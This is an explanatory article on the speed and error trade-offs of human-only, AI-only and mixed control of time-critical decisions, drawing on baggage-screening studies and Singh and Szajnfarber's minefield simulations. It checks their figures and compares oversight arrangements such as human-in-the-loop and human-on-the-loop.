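# Speed and error in human-only and AI-only control of time-critical decisions

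## What is traded when a person or an AI decides against the clock

A time-critical decision is one whose value falls, or whose harm grows, the longer it takes. At a metro station entrance, for example, an X-ray machine takes a picture of each passenger's bag, and a person or an automated system has to decide whether the picture shows a knife or a gun while the queue gets longer. Under human-only control, a person makes every decision without any AI judgement. Under AI-only control, an automated system makes every decision, and no person can change one in time to matter.

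People are usually expected to be slow and careful, and machines fast and occasionally wrong. Singh and Szajnfarber, in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, found this in a simulated minefield, where people alone hit no mines but took about twice as long on one map as an AI alone, which hit at least one mine in a fifth of its runs. Engineers describe such a result in terms of performance, here meaning how fast the task gets done, and risk, meaning how often or how badly the system fails. Whether slower or faster is better depends on a calculation that is the same for people and machines.

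### Missed hazards and false alarms

A missed hazard is a dangerous case classified as safe (a false negative). A false alarm is a safe case classified as dangerous (a false positive). Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave graduate students nine seconds per picture to find weapons in simulated metro baggage, with advice from a simulated detector. In its most reliable version the detector was right 90% of the time. Out of 100 bags, 30 of them dangerous, it would be expected to sort them like this:

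| | Bag is dangerous | Bag is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as dangerous | 27 found | 7 false alarms |
| Classified as safe | 3 missed hazards | 63 cleared |

A classifier usually reaches a yes or no by comparing its confidence, the probability it attaches to its own answer, with a threshold. Zhou also had a version of the detector that graded its answers on a four-step scale of "danger", "warning", "possible safe" and "safe", so the same detector can be assessed at several thresholds. The last column below uses an invented figure of two minutes to search each flagged bag by hand.

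| Which bags staff search | Missed hazards | False alarms | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "danger" | 6 | 3 | 54 minutes |
| "Danger" and "warning" | 3 | 7 | 68 minutes |
| All except "safe" | 1 | 14 | 86 minutes |
| Every bag | 0 | 70 | 200 minutes |

The detector distinguishes knives from umbrellas equally well in every row, and only the threshold changes. Each step down the table adds more false alarms per avoided miss than the step before. The first step avoids three misses and adds four false alarms, while the last avoids one miss and adds 56.

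In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) used a simulated mine detector with sonar images of the seabed. It made 17 mistakes per 100 images at each of two settings. One setting gave 6 false alarms and 11 missed mines, and the other gave 12 false alarms and 5 missed mines. Mine detectors in real use are typically set to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer mines, because missing a mine is much worse than checking an image again.

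A person or machine that calls everything dangerous will miss no hazards, as in the bottom row of the table. So a claim that either one "avoids all hazards" means little without the number of false alarms and the time taken. False alarms are a bigger problem when hazards are rare. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that modern explosives detectors for cabin baggage catch 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of harmless bags. If one bag in 10,000 held a bomb (an invented rate), a detector at the good end of both ranges would still raise about 600 false alarms for every bomb it scanned.

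### Time and accumulated risk

When decisions come one after another, the total time is

T = F + n × t

where F is the fixed time that no decision-maker can shorten, n is the number of decisions and t is the time for each. Suppose 200 bags need 10 minutes just to travel along the belt. A person at 9 seconds a bag adds 30 minutes, for a total of 40. A classifier at one second a bag adds a little over 3 minutes, for a total of about 13. The classifier decides nine times as fast, but the job finishes only three times as fast, and even an instantaneous classifier could not do better than four times. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this limit (known in computing as Amdahl's law) to office work with AI. It is a reason to be wary of speed comparisons that time only the decision.

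Risk accumulates differently. Let m be the chance that one decision lets a hazard through. The chance of at least one missed hazard in n independent decisions is

1 − (1 − m)^n

because (1 − m)^n is the chance that all n go well. With m = 2% and n = 10 this comes to about 18%. With n = 50 it is about 64%. An error rate that sounds tolerable for one bag can be intolerable for a shift. Note that m is lower than the classifier's miss rate whenever some cases are harmless: the detector in the two-by-two table misses 10% of dangerous bags, but only 3% of all bags are dangerous ones that it lets through.

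The 18% chance of at least one miss in ten decisions assumes that the misses are independent. If a classifier fails on one unfamiliar type of knife, it will probably fail on the next knife of that type too. In the extreme case, where all ten decisions succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one miss falls to 2%, but any failure produces ten misses. The average number of misses, n × m, is the same either way.

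A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lijo notes that after k checked cases without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k). For 100 cases, that is about 3%. Someone who has screened 100 bags without a miss might therefore still have roughly a one-in-four chance of missing something in the next ten.

### What delay costs, and when the slower option pays

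To compare a slow option with a fast one, time and errors need a common unit. Expected loss supplies it:

expected loss = cost of delay + expected missed hazards × cost of each + expected false alarms × cost of each

Sheridan and Parasuraman had already addressed the error side of this trade in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). They proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing each one's chances of a miss and of a false alarm, weighted by the value of right and wrong answers and by how often failures occur.

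The loss from delay is harder to measure because it varies in how it grows over time as well as in its size. In *Time-Critical Action*, a paper on trauma care, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) write the value of an outcome as u(A, H, t), where A is the action, H the true state of affairs and t the delay. In one common pattern, which they call urgency, the loss grows with every minute, as it does for a patient bleeding internally. Another is a deadline, where waiting does almost no harm up to a certain moment and a great deal after it, and often nobody knows exactly when that moment will come. Their expected cost of delayed action is the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. A companion measure doesn't assume that the later action will be the best one, so it includes the combined loss from delay and misdiagnosis.

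The effect of a delay also depends on what happens before anyone decides. If the X-ray belt stops while a bag is undecided, the queue waits longer, but if the belt keeps running, the bag is let through. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe a much more dangerous case at NASA's Mission Control. When a Space Shuttle engine seemed to fail in the middle of a burn, letting the burn continue could destroy the engine or the whole vehicle, while halting it too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. More sensor readings might show which error was the danger, but the burn continued while controllers read them. Horvitz and Barry therefore subtract the expected harm of the delay from the value of the information, and a careful human check involves the same trade-off.

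Now suppose the slower, safer option takes D extra minutes per task and avoids e errors per task. It is worth choosing when

e × cost of one error > D × cost of one minute

or, dividing through, when one avoided error is worth more than D / e minutes. That ratio is the extra time spent for each error avoided. Lijo gives an example in which an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. The break-even point is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes. If a defect costs 1,000 minutes to put right, the tool saves 18 minutes and loses 30. If it costs 300, the tool saves 18 and loses 9. Readers who disagree about the stakes can use the same ratio and come to different decisions.

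The rule assumes that every minute of delay does the same harm, which isn't true when there is a deadline. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, measured the losses from delay and from worse judgement separately in a real-time shooting game. They compared a scripted player that answered at once, the same script delayed by as long as a small learned model takes to answer, and the learned model itself. The gap between the first two players is the loss from delay, and the gap between the last two is the loss from worse judgement. On one computer, each loss was between 6 and 9 percentage points of shooting accuracy. On another, which almost never skipped a step of the game, the loss from delay vanished and most of the loss from worse judgement remained. They then simulated a conveyor belt with a deadline of 400 milliseconds.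 Once answers came later than that, the better decider lost its advantage because the part had already gone past.

Speeding up a decision-maker can also change its accuracy. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tested language models on streams of text in which the right decision kept changing. With its reasoning step switched off, the model Terra answered 0.77 seconds sooner and stayed accurate enough for its timed score to rise. The same change made Luna 1.13 seconds faster, but its accuracy when tested without a clock fell by 46 percentage points, and its timed score also fell.

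The rule also changes when errors lead to further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of human review of an AI system's actions against the harm it prevents. If each unreviewed action does its harm separately, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. If unreviewed mistakes feed into later actions, the best policy can be to review only some of them. In one worked case, the harm per action starts at a third of the cost of a review, but it is still best to review about a fifth of the actions.

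### The frontier

Some comparisons need no prices at all. Here are three invented ways to screen the same batch of bags:

| Option | Minutes | Expected missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 |
| B | 40 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 2 |

B is both faster and safer than C, so nobody who cares only about time and missed hazards should pick C, however bad they think a miss is. C is dominated, meaning that another option is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. A and B form the frontier, the set of options that are not dominated. Choosing between them requires deciding how many minutes avoiding a miss is worth. B takes 20 minutes longer than A but avoids two misses, so it is the better choice if avoiding a miss is worth more than 10 minutes.

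Whether one option dominates another depends on which outcomes are counted. If C raised far fewer false alarms than B, and false alarms mattered, C could be the better choice.

These definitions don't imply that people are at the safe end of the frontier, or even on it. Huegli and colleagues tested professional airport screeners on bombs hidden inside electronic devices, with at most 15 seconds per image. When the devices were X-rayed in separate trays, screeners working alone found fewer bombs than screeners with a detector's advice, who found fewer than the detector would have found by itself at the 75% hit rate the researchers had set. The advised screeners dismissed 42% of the detector's correct alarms. But the screeners working alone raised only about half as many false alarms as the advised group, whose false alarm rate was no higher than the detector's. So neither the screeners working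 alone nor the detector did better on both kinds of error, and part of the gap may come from their different thresholds for raising an alarm. The screeners were also looking for guns and knives, which the detector ignores.

### In the loop and on the loop

Human-only and AI-only control are the extreme cases of what engineers call an arrangement, a particular division of tasks and authority between people and AI. Two common labels for the arrangements in between are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and writers use both loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent or change them.

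At the metro station, a screener who must press a button before any bag moves on is in the loop, even if the AI has already recommended an answer and the screener presses without looking. A screener who watches the AI clear bags and can press a stop button is on the loop. The time of a screener in the loop is part of t for every decision, while the time of a screener on the loop counts only when they step in. But a screener on the loop can lower m only by stepping in before the bag has gone.

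Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, recommend a human in the loop where there is plenty of time between decisions, as in planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where people may not decide fast enough. This is sensible, though work that is too fast for a human in the loop to approve may also be too fast for a human on the loop to veto. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is present, but the braking is over before the driver could correct it. The car is under AI-only control for that decision, although someone may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

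The same car might require the driver's confirmation for every lane change, so the labels apply to a particular decision, not to a whole machine. They can also vary from case to case. A bag scanner might clear the images it classifies with high confidence and pass the rest to a screener, which is called deferral. The screener is then in the loop only for the deferred bags, which wait on the belt if the screener is slow. Any bag the scanner clears by mistake goes through without the screener checking it.

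## The minefield simulation that compared people alone with AI alone

Singh and Szajnfarber built their minefield model for a student competition, the Trusted AI Challenge. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a network of US universities that does research for the Defense Department, ran the competition from summer 2024 to spring 2025, with sponsorship from the Defense Department's research office and the Army's Armaments Center. Szajnfarber, a professor at George Washington University, was also SERC's chief scientist.

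The teams had to work with an AI that made important decisions and was unreliable in some situations. According to SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (2024), project leader Peter Beling of Virginia Tech told a workshop that the teams "could do anything to manage the circumstances except improve the AI". They could change who looked at which pictures, who made the final decision and which route the vehicle took.

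*Trusted Artificial Intelligence Systems Engineering Challenge* (Beling, 2023), the original plan for the competition, explains the reasoning behind this rule with the example of an AI that predicts faults in a machine. The AI was 99.7% accurate on the machine as it left the factory. After a successful repair, its accuracy fell to 78% because the repaired machine gave slightly different readings, and retraining raised it only to 91%. If 91% isn't good enough, engineers can wait for better AI or change something else, such as how mechanics tighten the bolts.

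Seven university teams entered the competition and six finished. Judges scored the teams' engineering methods by rating their own agreement with twelve statements. The scores did not depend on crossing times or mines, so there is no ranking of crossing times to check any one team's model against.

### The crossing

The scenario was called FireDog in the 2023 plan, Silverfish on Singh and Szajnfarber's slides, and finally Operation Safe Passage. Troops need a safe path through a minefield. A drone films the ground ahead, and an AI detector or a human expert judges from the footage where the mines are. An unmanned ground vehicle then drives the route and clears any mine it meets. According to Saliba (2025), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering*, the aim was to balance speed, safety and trustworthiness.

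*Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (Beling, 2024) set the rules for the early stages. The expert is more accurate than the AI "in some cases" but slower. The ground vehicle detects and clears every mine on its route. The main measure of success is the time needed to chart and clear a path, and lethality is considered only later. So in the stage for which Singh and Szajnfarber built their first model, a missed mine could delay the troops but not kill anyone.

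Both the AI and the human expert do better on some kinds of ground than on others. INCOSE's systems engineering magazine, *INSIGHT* (2026), prints the placeholder AI accuracies that the teams received at the start for a 10-by-10 grid. The AI is right at least 94% of the time in 58 squares, but only 56% or 57% of the time in 19, which is little better than chance. A team could avoid those squares, send them to the expert or accept the risk. Purdue University's team ended up preferring the human on rocky and swampy ground and the AI on sand and in woods.

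*Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives* (Singh, 2026), a dissertation that grew partly out of this work, relates the crossing to the Canadian Traveler Problem, a route-planning puzzle in which a traveller has a map but finds out whether a road is blocked only by going there. The minefield version is easier because the drone gives an imperfect forecast of each road and the vehicle can remove the obstacle, but it is stricter because the vehicle may not turn back.

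### The first model, step by step

Singh gave the talk on 18 September 2024 in Arlington, Virginia, according to the programme in SERC's *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2024* (2024). This was after the competition's summer stage and shortly before the teams were due to get a shared simulator. In Beling's November 2024 slides of the same title, a more realistic problem had replaced the "toy problem", and the AI and human accuracies now reflected data from test events. The accuracies in the September model were therefore probably placeholders rather than measurements of any real detector or expert.

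Singh and Szajnfarber began with policies that require human judgment or oversight but don't specify what the person does. A US Defense Department directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They had already expanded two broad ideas of human control into 11 specific arrangements, and they wanted to compare arrangements on a single problem.

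Their map is a small network of links between a start and an end, over wooded, sandy, rocky and grassy ground. A crossing goes like this:

1. At each junction, the drone scans every link that leads onward, at one minute per link.
2. The AI or the expert classifies each link as clear or not clear and attaches a confidence. The AI takes 1 minute per link and the expert takes 30.
3. The system ranks the links. A link classified as clear with high confidence comes out ahead of one classified as clear with low confidence.
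4. The ground vehicle drives the chosen link, which takes 20 minutes. If there is a mine on it, clearing the mine takes another 40.
5. The same steps follow at the next junction until the vehicle reaches the end.

AI-only and human-only control differ in step 2. The two work at different speeds, and Singh and Szajnfarber also assumed that the AI's accuracy varies a lot and the expert's varies less. In their results, a "mine hit" is a mine on a link that the vehicle drove.

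### What they found

The AI alone crossed in 67 minutes without hitting a mine in 80% of runs. It hit one mine in 18.4% of runs and two in 1.6%. People alone hit no mines in any run. Singh and Szajnfarber also tested a mixed arrangement, in which a person reviews the AI's answers, and reported these averages:

| | AI alone | Mixed arrangement | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to cross | 75.6 | 101.8 | 212 |
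| Mines hit per crossing | 0.26 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On this evidence, the mixed arrangement is as safe as people alone and takes less than half the time, though some of the figures on the slides are inconsistent.

### Checking the figures

The arithmetic below is not Singh and Szajnfarber's, but it uses only their numbers. Since each mine adds 40 minutes, the AI's crossings should have taken 67, 107 or 147 minutes. The average is

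0.80 × 67 + 0.184 × 107 + 0.016 × 147 = 75.6 minutes

which is the figure in their table. The average number of mines is

0.184 × 1 + 0.016 × 2 = 0.216

which is not. If the AI had really hit 0.26 mines per crossing, its average time would have been 77.4 minutes. So 0.216 is more likely to be right, and 0.26 may simply be 0.216 with a digit missing.

A larger discrepancy concerns people alone. Singh and Szajnfarber's plot puts their crossing time at 137 minutes and the table of averages puts it at 212. People hit no mines, so there were no mine delays to pull the average away from the usual time, and the two figures ought to be the same. Both of them, and the AI's 67 minutes, fit one formula:

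crossing time without mines = 62 + 5 × minutes per analysis

This gives 67 with 1 minute per analysis, 137 with 15 minutes, and 212 with 30 minutes. The plot most likely came from an earlier version of the model in which the expert took 15 minutes. At the stated 30 minutes, people alone take 2.8 times as long as the AI's average. The more favorable "about twice as long" is based on the 137 figure.

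The formula has the same form as the total-time formula in the previous section, with 62 fixed minutes and five decisions. Three links at 20 minutes each would account for 60 of those minutes. The remaining two minutes are too few to scan five links one after another, so either some scanning overlapped with other work or this reconstruction is slightly off. Either way, the AI analyses a link 30 times as fast as the expert but completes a mine-free crossing only about three times as fast.

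Three links per crossing would also explain the AI's mine counts. If each link the AI chooses had an independent 7.2% chance of hiding a mine, the vehicle would hit no mines in 79.9% of crossings, one in 18.6% and two or more in 1.5%. These figures are close to the reported 80%, 18.4% and 1.6%.

### The mixed arrangement

In Singh and Szajnfarber's mixed arrangement, "human approver", the AI classifies the links as before, and a person then takes five minutes to decide whether its confidence is high enough. If the AI's answer is 50/50 or worse, the person reassigns the link for a fresh analysis, which takes 30 minutes when the expert does it. The vehicle gets no command until the person is satisfied, so the person is in the loop. This is also a form of deferral, but a person decides when to defer.

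The average crossing took 101.8 minutes, 34.8 more than a mine-free crossing by the AI alone. If the person spent five minutes reviewing each of five links, the reviews took 25 minutes and left 9.8 for expert analysis, enough for about a third of one analysis. If the person instead reviewed all the links at a junction together, three reviews took 15 minutes and left enough time for about two-thirds of an analysis. Under either assumption, the expert analysed an average of less than one link per crossing, compared with five under human-only control.

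That is a very good use of the expert's time, and it depends on the AI's confidence being informative. The person looks at the AI's confidence and does not search the footage for mines. For the mine count to reach zero, nearly all the mines the AI would have driven onto must have been on links where, by its own estimate, it was guessing. Any confident mistake would have gone uncorrected, because the rule gives the person no reason to question it.

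Real detectors may be wrong without their confidence falling. This can happen when a classifier works in unfamiliar conditions, and INCOSE notes that the competition's detectors had been trained in conditions that didn't fully match the mission. How often the person reassigns a link also depends on the confidence cut-off. The lowest accuracy in the placeholder grid is 56%, and if the AI had reported those accuracies as its confidence, the person would never have reassigned a link. In Singh and Szajnfarber's model, the AI's confidence must therefore have fallen below 56% at least some of the time.

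Still, sending the expert only the doubtful links works better than splitting whole crossings between people and the AI. If a commander used people alone for a random 19% of crossings and the AI alone for the rest, the average time would be the same 101.8 minutes, but the vehicle would hit 0.17 mines per crossing instead of about zero. Singh and Szajnfarber concluded that the tradeoffs between people and AI "are not linear", and warned that some arrangements may offer no clear advantage.

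### What an avoided mine costs

The break-even rule from the previous section uses the extra minutes spent per mine avoided. The comparison of the three options below uses 212 minutes for people alone and 0.216 mines for the AI.

| Change | Extra minutes | Mines avoided | Minutes per mine avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI alone to mixed | 26.2 | 0.216 | 121 |
| From AI alone to people alone | 136.4 | 0.216 | 631 |
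| From mixed to people alone | 110.2 | 0 | no mines avoided |

Adding a human approver takes about two extra hours for each mine avoided, while replacing the AI with people takes about ten and a half. With the slides' figure of 0.26 mines, these times fall to 1 hour 41 minutes and 8 hours 45 minutes, a difference that would change few people's judgment of the tradeoff.

The last row of the table doesn't depend on what a mine is worth. The mixed arrangement hits no more mines than people alone and takes less than half the time, so it dominates human-only control. It still does with the plot's figure of 137 minutes, which leaves people alone 35 minutes slower. The frontier therefore includes only the AI alone and the mixed arrangement, and excludes human-only control, the cautious option that many people would pick by instinct.

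Singh and Szajnfarber state that people alone always avoid all mines, but for the mixed arrangement they give only an average of 0.0, which could be rounded down from anything below 0.05. If the true average is above zero, people alone would be slightly safer than the mixed arrangement and would rejoin the frontier, but they would take at least 2,200 more minutes, or about a day and a half, for each additional mine avoided.

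The result also depends on the expert taking 30 minutes per link. If the formula above is right, a faster expert would speed up people alone much more than the mixed arrangement, which seldom uses the expert. The two would take the same time if the expert needed about five or six minutes per link. Below that, people alone would be faster and still safe, so there would be no reason to use the approver. Half an hour is a long time to study one stretch of road. The people who screened X-ray images in the previous section had only seconds for each, though their task was different. Beling's ground rules specify only that the expert is slower than the AI.

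The averages already include the 40 minutes it takes to clear each mine. The 121 minutes are on top of that, so a mine would have to add about 161 minutes in total, rather than the model's 40, for the approver to be worth having. If time were all that mattered, AI-only control would be the best of the three options, so the case for involving a person depends entirely on harm that the model leaves out.

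### What "always avoids all mines" rests on

The perfect record of people alone depends first on how accurate Singh and Szajnfarber assumed the expert to be, which can be estimated. The smallest number of runs that could produce shares of 80%, 18.4% and 1.6% is 125, split into 100, 23 and 2. If people alone also had 125 runs of three links each, a perfect record would be unlikely unless the chance of a mine on a chosen link was below about 0.8%. For the AI, that chance was about 7.2%, nine times that limit.

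Suppose that a quarter of all links are mined (an invented figure), that a classifier is equally accurate on mined and clear links, and that the vehicle picks any link classified as clear. A 7.2% risk per link then corresponds to a classifier that is right 81% of the time, and a 0.8% risk to one that is right 98% of the time. Ranking the links by confidence would lower both requirements somewhat, but the expert would still have to be very accurate, and nobody had shown that real experts are. When the two researchers later gave their simulated experts accuracies of 65% to 85%, people alone also hit mines.

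By the formula for clean records in the previous section, if no mine is hit in 125 crossings, the true rate of hitting one could still be as high as 2.4%, or about one crossing in 42. With 1,000 clean runs, the limit would be 0.3%. More runs are easy to do in a simulation and would soon give a precise estimate of the risk in the model, but they would add nothing to our knowledge of real experts, because every run repeats the same assumption about them.

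The map also helped. People can avoid every mine only if a mine-free route always exists. The AI's average time is exactly what it would be if every mine-free crossing took 67 minutes, which suggests that going around a suspicious link never made the trip longer. False alarms would then add almost no time, so an expert could reject every doubtful link as long as one good link remained. On a map with long detours, the same caution would add minutes or force the vehicle onto a mined link. The September results count only the mines hit, while the measures of risk in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) include both missed mines and false alarms.

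In the model, a vehicle that hits a mine stops, spends 40 minutes clearing it and drives on. For real troops, the consequences would depend largely on where they were at the time. In *Trusted AI SE*, the University of Arizona team's account of the same problem, Cornejo, Salado and colleagues ask whether the soldiers should wait until the whole path is clear, walk with the vehicle or follow some distance behind it. A missed mine may only delay soldiers who wait, provided the vehicle finds and clears everything on its route. But it could kill soldiers walking beside the vehicle, and avoiding that would seem well worth 121 minutes.

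Soldiers could also die while waiting. If a battalion lost one soldier to enemy fire for every two hours it stood at the edge of the minefield, and each mine hit killed one soldier, the delay from using an approver would kill about as many soldiers as the approver saved. The delay under human-only control would kill about five times as many as that control saved. These casualty rates are invented, since the model doesn't include any.

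Lethal danger might also change how the person behaves. The approver in the model follows a fixed rule and never gets frightened, rushed or too trusting. In its summary of the competition's first stage, SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Systems Engineering Challenge* (2024) cites studies in which people trusted AI more when the risks seemed lower, which might lead a frightened approver to call in the expert too often. But it also describes an experiment in which artificial smoke filled a hallway, an alarm sounded, and most participants followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" that had already proved unreliable instead of leaving by the clearly marked exit they had come in through. An approver who trusted the AI that much would accept 50/50 answers, and the mixed arrangement would hit about as many mines as the AI alone while spending five minutes on every review.

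## What changed in the larger minefield simulation

In the first minefield model, people alone hit no mines because the simulated expert was almost never wrong. Singh and Szajnfarber dropped that assumption in two later versions, presented in September 2025 and June 2026. The 2026 version is larger, with 21 arrangements and 5,000 simulated crossings per environment. Its experts start out right only 65–85% of the time and become less accurate as they work. People are still slower than the AI, but whether they are safer now depends on the ground and on how many roads they have already judged.

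### Naming the arrangements

Before Singh and Szajnfarber could compare arrangements of human and AI control, they had to define how the arrangements differ. Their paper *Preposition Salad* (2025) argues that government, industry and academia use terms like "human-in-the-loop" and "human-AI teaming" so inconsistently that nobody can tell what kind of oversight they mean. Their *Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight* (2025) sorts out the terms, starting from whose action is strictly necessary for a decision to go through.

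If only one party's action is necessary, the other can either oversee it or take on work that it delegates. *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives* explains the difference: an overseer chooses when to step in, while a delegate acts only when the primary actor hands something over. Either role can be direct, as when the overseer takes the controls, or indirect, as when it gives a warning or changes a setting. That produces eight types:

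| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts and AI oversees | AI-on-the-loop | AI-over-the-loop |
| A person acts and can delegate to AI | AI-along-the-loop | AI-under-the-loop |
| AI acts and a person oversees | Human-on-the-loop | Human-over-the-loop |
| AI acts and can delegate to a person | Human-along-the-loop | Human-under-the-loop |

A car that beeps when it drifts out of its lane has AI over the loop, and a car that steers itself back has AI on the loop. Both cars could have the same camera and lane-detection software.

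If both the person and the AI must act, the person is in the loop, which adds three more types. A "human approver" accepts or rejects one plan, a "human selector" chooses among several, and in a "human-AI team" each does part of the work. The two types of human oversight also split by timing. For example, a person can veto the AI's action before it is final or give feedback afterwards. With those splits, there are 13 mixed arrangements, with people alone at one end of the range and AI alone at the other.

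### Seven ways to classify and three ways to route

The new map is a square grid of junctions, each joined by road to all its neighbours, including diagonal ones. A straight road takes 20 minutes to drive, and a diagonal one takes just over 28. Clearing a mine adds 60 minutes, up from 40 in the first model.

The system plans the shortest route to the goal as if there were no mines. As before, the AI or the expert uses the drone's footage to classify the roads on that route. If a road is classified as "not clear", the system classifies every other road at that junction and chooses between them.

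There are seven ways to classify a road:

- Human only: a person classifies every road.
- AI only: the AI classifies every road.
- Human-AI team: the person takes grassy and rocky roads, and the AI takes swampy, sandy and wooded ones.
- Human approver: the AI classifies, and the person either accepts its answer or, if its confidence is too low, does the classification again.
- AI-along-the-loop: the person classifies first and asks the AI when unsure. If they disagree, the more confident answer counts.
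- Human-along-the-loop: the same, but the AI goes first and asks the person.
- AI-on-the-loop: both classify every road. If they disagree, the person's answer counts unless the AI is at least five percentage points more confident.

Three routing rules determine where the vehicle goes after a road is reported as "not clear". Under "AI only" routing, the system considers the roads that still lead towards the goal and takes the one with the lowest expected time. Under "human selector", it ranks the roads for safety and for progress, adds the ranks together, and breaks ties in favour of safety. "Executive command" starts like AI-only routing but switches to the safest-looking road after the vehicle hits a mine. If the crossing is taking twice as long as expected, it switches again, to the clear-looking road that makes the most progress.

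Seven times three gives the 21 arrangements. Some combine human and AI control despite their names. For example, human-only classification with AI-only routing isn't human-only control, because the AI picks the detours.

The expected time in the AI's routing rule is

expected time = C × driving time + (1 − C) × (driving time + clearing time)

where C is the confidence that the road is clear. A 20-minute road classified as clear with 70% confidence comes to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 minutes. A diagonal road classified as clear with 90% confidence comes to about 34, so the AI would prefer it even though it is longer.

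This rule probably makes roads look worse than they are. In the simulation a classifier's confidence equals its accuracy, and in the map-size experiment only a quarter of the roads have mines. Suppose 100 of 400 roads are mined and a classifier is right 70% of the time on both mined and clear roads. It labels 240 roads clear, and 210 of those (87.5%) are. The true expected time on a road labeled clear is 27.5 minutes, not 38. The classifier flags the other 160 roads as mined, but most of those (90) are clear, so many detours at this accuracy are unnecessary.

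### What the inputs say about people and AI

Accuracy depends on the ground:

| Ground | AI is right | Person is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sandy | 80–85% | 70–80% |
| Grassy | 65–75% | 75–85% |
| Swampy | 60–70% | 65–70% |
| Wooded | 55–75% | 65–75% |
| Rocky | 55–75% | 70–85% |

Singh and Szajnfarber chose these ranges to reflect a common belief that AI can beat people in narrow circumstances but gets much worse when circumstances change, while people are steadier. The ranges are not measurements of a detector or of any group of experts.

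At the midpoint of each accuracy range, with equal amounts of each kind of ground, the person is right 74% of the time and the AI 69.5%. If a quarter of roads are mined, about 10.5% of the roads the person calls clear have a mine, compared with 12.8% for the AI. In the first model, the same kind of estimate gave a risk of about 7% per road for the AI and close to zero for the expert. The new accuracy ranges therefore removed most of the safety advantage of human-only control before the new simulation was run.

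The human-AI team also averages 74% by this calculation, the same as the person. The team would be more accurate if the person also classified roads in swamps and woods, where people do slightly better than the AI. Giving those roads to the AI saves time, because the person, who is slower, then handles only two of the five kinds of ground.

### Longer crossings and tired people

For the first experiment, the researchers enlarged the map in six steps from 5 × 5 junctions to 15 × 15, kept mines on 25% of roads, and switched on fatigue. Each decision a person makes lowers the bottom of their accuracy range by 0.3 points and the top by 0.2. These reductions stop after 70 decisions, when they total 35 points. The confidence thresholds for accepting the AI's answers or delegating also fall by half a point per decision, so the person becomes more willing to do either.

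On small maps, all the arrangements hit similar numbers of mines. As the maps grew, human-only classification and the human approver became much riskier. A longer crossing has more mines, but AI-only classification was no worse on the last road than on the first. The human-AI team was fairly robust, and the other three arrangements were much less sensitive to map size than the two that got worse.

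Part of this follows from the fatigue rule. The midpoint of the person's range falls by a quarter of a point per decision, so the person's average lead of 4.5 points over the AI is gone after 18 decisions. The lead lasts for 50 decisions on rocky ground and 10 in a swamp, and on sand the person starts with no lead.

A vehicle travelling from corner to corner needs at least 4 roads on the smallest map and 14 on the largest. A person who is right 74% of the time flags about 38% of roads, and each flag at an inner junction requires about six more classifications. The shortest crossing therefore takes roughly 13 decisions on the smallest map and 46 on the largest, so a crossing would reach 18 decisions on the largest map but might not on the smallest.

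| Who classifies | Right | Share of "clear" roads with a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the start | 74% | 10.5% |
| AI at any time | 69.5% | 12.8% |
| Person after 46 decisions | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| Person after 70 decisions | 56.5% | 20.4% |

With no classifier, the share would be 25%, so consulting a fully tired person barely helps. By these estimates, the person is still slightly ahead of the AI at the end of a small map but falls behind partway through a large one. Halving the fatigue rate would move the crossover to 36 decisions. Whether real experts tire at anything like this rate has to be tested, and Singh and Szajnfarber caution that a drop in vigilance isn't inevitable.

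Less predictably, the person's fatigue affected the vehicle quite differently across the mixed arrangements. The human-AI team asks the person about only some of the roads, so the person tires later, but the human approver has no such protection. Suppose the approver starts by accepting any answer with at least 70% confidence (an invented threshold). After 30 decisions, the threshold has fallen to 55%, the AI's lowest accuracy, and the approver accepts everything from then on. Until then, the approver still redoes some of the AI's work, with declining accuracy and nobody to check the result.

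That changes the conclusion from the first model, which favoured a tireless approver backed by a nearly perfect expert. The larger model still leaves out the possibility that tired people slow down, which would make things worse.

### One kind of ground at a time

In the second experiment, Singh and Szajnfarber replaced the mixed map with maps that were entirely sandy, grassy, swampy, wooded or rocky. Depending on the arrangement, the difference between the best and worst ground was 232 to 954 minutes (almost 16 hours) of crossing time and 1.0 to 1.8 mines per crossing.

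Performance varied least from map to map under human-only classification and AI-along-the-loop, both of which have a person classify first. It varied most under human-along-the-loop and the human approver, which have the AI classify first. Neither of the two more consistent arrangements was the fastest or the safest on every kind of ground.

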